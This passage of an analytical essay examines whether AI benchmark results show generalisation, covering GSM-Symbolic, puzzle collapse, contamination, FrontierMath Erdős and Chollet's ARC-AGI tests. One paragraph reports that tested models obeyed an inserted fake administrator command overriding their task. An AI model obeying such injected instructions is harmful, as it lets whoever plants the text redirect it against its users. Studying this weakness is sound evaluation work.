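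*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After adjustment for this difference, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those four may simply have been worse at arithmetic with large numbers.

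A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, and a test with only 100 templates can easily miss a small drop. Nearly all of the original 25 models did worse, but they all answered the same questions, so a single cause, such as the larger numbers, could have lowered all their scores. The evidence that changed names and numbers made these models fail is therefore weak.

Mirzadeh's team found a much larger effect when they added an irrelevant remark to problems. In their version of the kiwi problem, five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across a set of such problems, one small model's accuracy fell by over 65%, and even o1-preview, then among the strongest models, declined significantly. For several models, seeing eight worked versions of the same question without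 the remark hardly helped. Długosz's team did not re-examine these problems, so their criticism does not cover this result.

The meaning of the result is less clear. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so a pupil might also assume that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with an ideal reasoner, not with children's scores. Still, o1-mini's answer is wrong because small kiwis still count as kiwis, and one would expect a model to subtract them if it had learned to turn every number in a question into an operation.

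In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used the same 100 questions to test somewhat later models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. She generated 4,473 altered versions of the questions, with seven kinds of change at up to five levels of severity. For each kind, she recorded the level at which a model's accuracy first fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered questions. The stronger models coped well with rewording, spelling mistakes and changes of format. Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped with irrelevant and superfluous text, which still made the weaker GPT-4o-mini fail.

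All four of her models also failed when she added an instruction that conflicted with the task, such as a supposed administrator's command to override it. When a question rested on an impossible premise, all four calculated an answer instead of flagging the problem, though they reliably flagged questions that left out essential information.

Obeying a false administrator is a serious weakness, but it may come from training models to follow instructions, and it is weak evidence about whether they can do the arithmetic. The impossible premises are better evidence for the critics, because the models carried out a familiar procedure without checking that it made sense. The weakness that made GSM-Symbolic famous seems to have shrunk in better models, while a related one remains. Golsefid didn't test any of the leading models of 2026.

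### Longer puzzles and new combinations

Another way to measure distance from the training data is to steadily lengthen a problem while keeping its rules the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

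"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning, testing both on puzzles. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving the models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the failure.

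Such a collapse needn't mean that a model has failed to understand the puzzle. Shojaee's team required every move to be right, so errors accumulate as they do in Majumdar's long outputs. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve eight disks in 77% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and twelve disks in under 2%.

Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two other objections. First, the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required more text than the models could produce in one answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 disks. Second, the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

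These objections remove much of the evidence for a general collapse, but they don't explain one strange result. A model that could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, failed at the river puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution and takes only 11. Shojaee's team suggested that the model had seen many more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training, though nobody outside the developer could check the training data. If that is right, familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the number of moves in this case, as critics who attribute models' success to interpolation would predict.

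Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small language models from scratch. The models learned to transform strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and another rotated the string, turning APPLE into EAPPL. In one experiment, the researchers trained the models on three of the four ways to apply two operations in sequence and tested them on the fourth. The models almost never got it right, though they had practised each operation. A small amount of training on the missing combination fixed the failure.

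This is a clear failure of compositional generalisation, because the researchers knew exactly what the models had been trained on. But that control also limits how far the result applies. Training a tiny model on only three combinations does little to make it learn operations as reusable parts, whereas a large model's training data contains millions of procedures combined in different ways. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that writing out steps is enough to produce generalisation, but it doesn't show that models trained on far more varied data have the same limitation.

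### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. One way to detect it is to compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its data ended, and much worse on later ones. A sharp fall at exactly that date is difficult to explain without contamination, although the later problems might also have been harder.

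The most important recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. For well over a year, AI companies reported their models' scores on it as evidence of progress in programming. Because the projects are public, the programmers' own fixes are on the internet, where AI companies collect training data.

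In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined the 138 problems that models often failed and judged that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Contamination raises scores, because a model can reproduce a repair it has seen, while faulty tests lower them by rejecting correct repairs. About 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests, so a model that always wrote a correct repair might score as little as 84%. Above that level, a better score could partly reflect knowledge of what the original programmers happened to write, which makes scores near the top almost useless for comparing models.

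The earlier progress may have been real despite the audit's findings. For recall of known repairs alone to take a model from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them, contamination would have to be very widespread, and OpenAI reported it for only some problems. But nobody knows how much of any particular score came from recall, so the benchmark is poor evidence of generalisation even if the models did generalise.

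Contamination is also a matter of degree. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "the degree of contamination" of a problem with earlier literature, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes this as a spectrum. At one end, the complete solution is in the training data and the model reproduces it. Further along, the model applies or recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research. A model trained without any mathematics books would be free of contamination, but no one would expect it to do well, any more than they would expect it of a student who had never read one.

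### Problems with private answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. Nearly all of the problems are private, so a model can't have found the answers online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. In both runs it solved one problem that no other model had solved.

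However, OpenAI, which developed GPT-5 Pro, had seen many of the problems. It paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. Epoch AI later found faults throughout the collection and in June 2026 released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems (97.6%). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

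The correction makes the rise from 13% look somewhat larger than it was, because nobody can solve a faulty problem except by luck. Access to some of the solutions can't explain the final score. If the corrected problems all came from the original 50 and Epoch AI kept the same 20 to itself, at least 13 of the 43 were private, and GPT-6 Astra solved at least 12 of those. These problems are also far harder than the ones in GSM-Symbolic. But mathematicians wrote them with definite answers that someone already knew how to find, so solving them still falls short of original research.

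### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems rule out recall more completely, because there is no solution for a model to remember. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the prolific Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose them from 652 still open in August 2026. Many Erdős problems are obscure, and some that AI systems had solved earlier needed only a small change to a known technique. Bloom therefore picked only problems whose solution would deserve publication in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

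Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The test software accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated conjecture, and it guards against cheating. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

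GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems within these limits, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. It attempted 56 of the remaining 63 problems two to five times each, for 172 attempts, and solved none. The further attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run.

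One of the additional solutions settled a question from 1931. Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set add up to the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, meet this condition, and the largest is 2^(n−1). Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 0.22 × 2^n, and Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

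The model could not have remembered that proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that no model tested has a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and all of the problems were still open in August. Repeated solutions also count slightly against the idea that the model retrieved a half-finished argument. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, and after a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments.

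The model could still have been recombining known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians often solve open problems this way, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. They think experts will need time to judge how new the ideas are. But recombining known techniques to solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades is compositional generalisation. If it also counts as interpolation, then interpolation can produce publishable mathematics.

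Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's results in research mathematics as an "existence proof", which requires only one success, however low the success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two of 68 problems (3%), so it usually failed at problems of this kind, at least on a budget of $300. The requirement to use Lean may have hidden some of its ability. In an earlier case, a proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

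By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. These results make it harder to argue that the first successes were flukes. They don't give a new success rate, because companies seldom disclose how many problems their systems attempted and failed, or how much they spent. Tao had complained about earlier announcements because the public hears about the successes and not the failures.

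### Research without a checker

Most research has neither a question as precise as a conjecture nor a tool like Lean, which a model can use at any moment to check whether its proof is complete. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus the computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference.

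Both reviewers rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, which included surveying the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents judged poorly which ideas to pursue and when the evidence was good enough.

In the study of personas, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. In the other study, the agent tested a few possible signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their money unspent. They obtained many reviews from AI systems, which identified several of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised, but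 the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims.

This is a small study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. GPT-6 Astra was not part of the study. Before the experiments, twelve of the researchers' collaborators gave a median estimate of about 30% for the chance of a favourable review. Most of them expected technical errors to defeat the agents, but the agents handled the engineering better than they predicted.

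The contrast with the Erdős results fits how developers have trained models, with reinforcement learning concentrated on subjects that have reliable checkers, such as mathematics and programming. Success there shows that models can go well beyond their training examples within a subject, but it doesn't show that they can do the same in subjects where they have had less training and attempts are hard to score. People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, and The Yale Review argues that this isn't true of AI systems. However, Zhang's team found that models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, though most of those benchmarks also consisted of questions with definite answers.

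Two research papers are too few to show whether the missing checker was the cause. The questions may have been harder, or the agents may have needed better software. More scaling could also help. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as scores for reinforcement learning, as they now use proof checkers. The AI reviewers in the study mostly rejected the agents' papers, as the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have agreed with the experts.

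## Skill and the ability to acquire it: Chollet's argument and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, makes the category-error argument most explicitly. He defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills, as distinct from the skills a system already has. By this definition, an AI system that proves difficult theorems after extensive mathematical training may still have little intelligence. Chollet also built a series of tests for the ability he thought was missing, so the results can show whether he was right about AI systems.

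### Automation and intelligence

In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet contrasts an automaton, which does what someone has programmed or trained it to do, with an intelligent agent, which adapts to situations nobody prepared it for. He thinks deep learning has only automated cognitive tasks, and concludes that "the 'intelligence' label in 'artificial intelligence' has been a category error."

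In June 2025 Chollet gave a talk in San Francisco called *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*. According to Summify's summary, *How We Get To AGI*, he compared intelligence to a road-building company and skills to a road network. Only the company can build a road to a town that has none, however many roads the network already has.

His argument against scaling runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to handle new situations by making efficient use of limited experience.
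2. With enough data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a fixed task without improving that ability.
3. So no amount of skill at fixed tasks amounts to intelligence.
4. A trained neural network is a fixed store of patterns and small programs. It can retrieve them but can't combine them into new programs.
5. Scaling enlarges the store without changing how the network works.
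6. So scaling produces more skill, but not intelligence.

In support of step 2, Chollet points out that with near-infinite training data, even a crude program could play video games at a superhuman level by finding the most similar past situation and copying what worked. But a small change to the rules would defeat it. He draws a similar lesson from chess. AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed chess as a goal because it seemed to require perception, reasoning and study, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 used a search method that worked only for similar board games. Sutton cites that victory as evidence of what computation can achieve, while Chollet sees it as a shortcut that taught researchers little about human intelligence.

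The first three steps are mainly about what "intelligence" should mean. Steps 4 and 5 are claims about how neural networks behave, so experiments can refute them. Chollet's evidence includes an error by early versions of ChatGPT, which answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. A trick question that is common online compares one kilo of each, and the model gave the usual answer to that question even though the weights were different. He says developers corrected such failures one at a time without fixing the underlying weakness.

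### A measure of learning efficiency

Chollet turned the first step into a measure in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". ARC Prize, the foundation that he and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, quotes the definition. A system's intelligence is its efficiency in acquiring skills "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". For a single task, a simplified version is:

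intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

- Skill is the score that the system reaches.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and is higher the less the training cases reveal about how to solve the test cases.
- Prior knowledge is the relevant information that the system had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant information that it received while learning the task.

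The overall measure averages the results for all the tasks in the chosen scope. Suppose that two systems both solve 80% of a set of new puzzles. Developers trained system A on a huge number of very similar puzzles, but trained system B on only a few, quite different ones. The units of information here are arbitrary.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.8 |
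| Prior knowledge | 50 | 50 |
| Experience | 950 | 50 |
| Result | 0.00008 | 0.0064 |

System B scores 80 times higher because it used a tenth of the information and its test was eight times as far from its training by this measure. An ordinary benchmark would give both systems the same score.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, explains that the formal version of his measure relies on algorithmic information theory. Nobody can therefore calculate it exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure exactly. It is also hard to decide which information is relevant to a task. A language model has read trillions of tokens, but perhaps very few of them help with a puzzle about coloured squares. A person has read far less, but has looked at objects since birth and has a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of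 years.

As a practical alternative, Chollet proposes controlling what a test requires. The test's designers choose tasks that need only knowledge everyone has, and make each task different enough from the others that nobody can practise for it. They then compare scores directly.

### From grid puzzles to games

The first of these tests was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows three or four pairs of grids, with an input and an output in each pair. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The test taker must work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. In an invented example, each input contains several coloured shapes, and each output contains only the largest one, turned on its side.

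Every task has its own rule, so memorising earlier answers helps little. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. They use no words or cultural symbols. The ARC Prize Foundation has since produced two harder versions, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Version | Introduced | Format | Main demand | Typical human time |
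|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Static grids | Finding a new rule from a few examples | 30 seconds per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Static grids | Combining several rules or applying them in sequence | 5 minutes per task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Interactive games | Exploring, working out the goal and planning | A few minutes for most games |

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic mechanics, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

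The designers tried to prevent players from succeeding through luck or familiarity alone. They ran random players for a million moves to check that none could complete a level beyond the first. They considered two games too similar if a single program that could solve both was no more than half as long as two separate programs put together.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human players. Thinking between moves does not affect it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, described this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. That description is only partly true, because the score covers what a player experiences in the game but not what a model learned in training. It therefore measures only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula.

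### The 2024 forecast and o3

Chollet's best evidence against scaling comes from ARC-AGI-1. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, developers scaled up pretrained language models by a factor of roughly 50,000 between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but scores on the test rose only from 0% to around 10%. Chollet expected most of the book's readers to score above 95%.

In June 2024, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet was sceptical that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI within a year, and said that if one did, how it did so would matter. In a lecture that August, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that apparent progress in some of the models' weak areas came from superficial fixes.

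OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. It scored 76% on ARC-AGI at a cost of about $200 per task, and 88% at over $20,000 per task. The second result took 172 times as much compute as the first, according to Willison (2025). Chollet accepted that o3 was the first AI system to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

He attributed the jump to test-time adaptation, in which a system reasons or learns during the test. In one form, test-time training, the system adjusts some of its parameters using the examples in the task. In another, it searches through many possible chains of reasoning or short programs for one that works. All the top entries in that year's ARC Prize competition used some form of adaptation, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-2*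 (2025) that progress required "moving beyond simply scaling the formerly prevailing deep learning paradigm".

The evidence for this diagnosis is good, at least if the scaling thesis is read as a claim about pretraining alone. Pretrained models without adaptation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But adaptation also depends on pretraining. The foundation says in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models work well only in subjects that the underlying model knows well and where answers can be checked exactly. The 50,000-fold comparison shows that larger pretrained models weren't enough, but not how well o3 would have done if OpenAI had started from a much smaller one.

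Whether the June forecast failed depends on whether o3 counts as a language model. The foundation calls such systems "LLM-based" but puts them in a separate class, large reasoning models. Chollet had said beforehand that the method would matter, so he didn't invent the distinction to defend his forecast. Still, anyone who bet against OpenAI's next model because of his scepticism would have lost within six months. o3 was also an example of scaling on the whole-recipe reading.

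### Training for the test

Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet reports that o3 dropped to the low double digits on a reasonable budget, and that pretrained models without adaptation fell back to about 0%. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computing resources, with a score of 24%. The team used synthetic puzzles, test-time training and a model with only 4 billion parameters. Commercial systems did better, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per task by having Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly test and revise its solutions.

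The ARC Prize Foundation came to suspect that developers had trained leading models on puzzles of this kind. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. This process can be repeated millions of times. The official tasks are private, but they resemble the public ones, so this training could make them familiar to the model. In Chollet's terms, a higher score would then reflect skill gained from extra training data rather than a better ability to acquire skills.

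The foundation cites as evidence a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC material. It is weaker evidence that the model's score came from practising millions of puzzles, because the model could have learned the colour code from web pages about the benchmark.

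### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts.

The dispute over harnesses began in July, with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on the official test, although it could complete Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only its past moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest moves as a game went on. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and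 the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that it kept company-specific features out of the official test to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. For GPT-6 Astra, however, it published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

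| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The model did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The Next Web (TNW) emphasised this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and pointed out that many reports had wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the official harness, and Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to TNW.

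The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The foundation had also listed memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, so software that manages a model's memory arguably does part of the test for it. But the adapter is fairer for comparing an AI system with a person. Human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and the adapter gives the model its own earlier reasoning without adding any information about the games.

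On that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is demanding because it is the median for only those people who completed the level. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimated from the logs of the public games that the average human tester would score 48%.

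ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep using more actions than people, even after the systems could complete the games. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have inferred how a game works.

### Costs and the claim of AGI

Chollet didn't accept o3's result as human-level, partly because of its cost. He argued that intelligence is about efficiency and that spending tens of thousands of dollars on one puzzle was like "cracking a code with a supercomputer". Costs have since fallen sharply. OpenAI's higher-scoring version of o3 cost more on a single ARC-AGI-1 task than Astra's best run cost on the entire ARC-AGI-3 test.

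People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Astra's best run cost as much as about 1,470 such attempts. The survey of the ARC benchmarks put the planned size of ARC-AGI-3 at over 150 games. Even if the run had covered 150, it would have cost about $125 per game, ten times as much as a person. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

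Astra needs fewer actions than people but far more money and energy. Chollet's criticism of o3 would apply to it too, but ARC-AGI-3's designers chose to measure efficiency only by actions. They reasoned that this would penalise blind trial and error and allow a direct comparison between people and machines. Having chosen this measure in advance, they could hardly reject Astra's result because of its computing costs.

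ARC Prize accepts that Astra passed ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and predictable, and each has a definite goal, so success in them doesn't show how efficiently a system would learn to run a school or develop a new scientific theory.

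### Learning with fixed parameters

One reply to Chollet is that scaling has already produced a process for acquiring skills. A language model can learn in context, picking up a new pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, the reply goes, then pretraining has produced some intelligence and not merely a collection of skills.

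Chollet answers that the model only appears to learn. He says it collected millions of small text-processing programs in training, and the examples in the prompt help it find one that fits. In his view, it cannot solve a problem with no direct equivalent in its training data. This reasonably explained why pretrained models did so badly on ARC-AGI-1, but it fits Astra's behaviour poorly. In unfamiliar games, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize tested it in another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat, then modelled moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened.

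ARC Prize warns that the scores from that harness aren't comparable with those of people, who had no such tools. The result is still relevant to Chollet's argument, because the model wrote and revised programs for a game as it learned the rules. Chollet had said that deep learning models cannot "synthesize brand-new programs" on their own to deal with substantially new situations, and had called program synthesis the missing piece.

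Step 4 of his argument also gives too much weight to the fact that a trained network is fixed. A processor's circuits are fixed too, but a computer can run programs written after it was built, because its memory changes. A language model that writes notes and reads them back can change its behaviour while its parameters stay the same. Astra's results fit this account, since its score rose so much when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

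Chollet can reply that all this is test-time adaptation, which is what he said AI systems needed. That is a fair defence of his diagnosis, but it doesn't help his case against the whole-recipe reading, which counts reasoning models as a product of scaling. He also expected a different solution, in which neural networks would guide a separate search through possible programs. If OpenAI built Astra much like its earlier reasoning models, a neural network can do more of that search itself than he expected.

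Another possibility is that developers trained Astra on many similar games, as ARC Prize suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the training data. But the checks for similarity between games make it harder to succeed this way than it was on ARC-AGI-1, where every task had the same format and the public and private tasks were very similar.

### A difference of kind or degree

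Parts of Chollet's account suggest that skill and intelligence differ by degree. He describes a spectrum of generalisation, from local (cases close to the training data) through broad (surprises within one field) to extreme (entirely unfamiliar situations). He also defines intelligence as a ratio. By that definition, a system that needs a million examples where a person needs three still has some intelligence, though very little.

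The same problem affects his contrast between retrieving programs and creating them. According to his kaleidoscope hypothesis, nothing in the world is entirely new, and an intelligent mind handles novelty by recombining a fairly small stock of abstractions. A language model that retrieves several small programs and applies them in a new order would be doing something similar. Chollet argues that language models' programs aren't modular enough, and he might say that they are too large or too unreliable to combine well, but these are criticisms of how well the models recombine programs.

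Chollet replies that there is still a sharp line between having no fluid intelligence and having some. He describes ARC-AGI-1 as practically a yes-or-no test, in which a system with no fluid intelligence scores near zero and one with any genuine fluid intelligence quickly scores very high. In a post that Willison reproduces, Chollet wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little information about how intelligent a system is.

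With this reply, Chollet sets a real threshold but concedes most of what advocates of scaling need here. If reasoning models meet that threshold, they are no longer the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent, and the remaining questions are how capable they can become and at what cost.

One can also reject Chollet's definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that our intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. On that view, accumulated skill might be another. We normally call an experienced doctor's diagnosis intelligent even if she now learns new procedures more slowly than her students. Chollet can reserve the word for learning, but someone who uses it more broadly disagrees with him about a definition and hasn't necessarily confused two categories.

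### The moving target

Chollet and his colleagues are open about making a new test whenever AI systems pass the old one. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" and says that new versions of the test are needed as AI improves.

However, the definition of intelligence behind the tests has stayed much the same since 2019. A series of tests can also be useful even if passing any one of them proves little. Being able to add two numbers, for example, is necessary for being a mathematician but not sufficient. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

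But if failure is evidence against AGI, success must be some evidence for it. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a system is a general learner, and thinks that a general learner would pass a certain test 95% of the time and any other system 20% of the time. That person should lower the estimate to under 1% if the system fails and raise it to about 35% if it passes. In its 2024 report, the foundation treated the fact that ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten after a five-month competition as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". It should therefore count the later successes as evidence that AI systems have come closer, and it does so when it calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

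The scaling thesis has also changed. The version Chollet criticised in 2023 held that a larger GPT-4 might lead to AGI, and the standard recipe did not yet include test-time adaptation of the kind o3 uses. It now does, so a phrase such as "roughly today's methods" covers what he said was missing. His evidence counts against the thesis as many people held it in 2023, but much less against a 2026 version that includes reasoning models.

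### Category error or empirical claim

Unlike the mistake of Ryle's visitor, Chollet's charge depends on experimental results. He treated it as an empirical claim by specifying what would count as intelligence, building tests for it, and changing his assessment of AI systems when o3 passed the first test.

Still, Chollet is right that skill at a task is different from the ability to acquire such skills, and that inferring the second from the first alone is a category error. A model's high score on an exam would not show that it could learn a new subject, even if it later proved able to. This objection to step 3 of the inference from compute to AGI holds whatever models score on ARC-AGI-3.

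The further claim, that scaling can produce only skill, is a forecast about a type of machine. It has held up fairly well for pretrained models without adaptation, and badly for systems that also use reinforcement learning and inference compute. Chollet has continued to make such forecasts. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, an invited talk in 2025, he said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In April 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 paper, to which he contributed, said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were "well outside our reach". ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation.

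## Whether strong performance is evidence of intelligence

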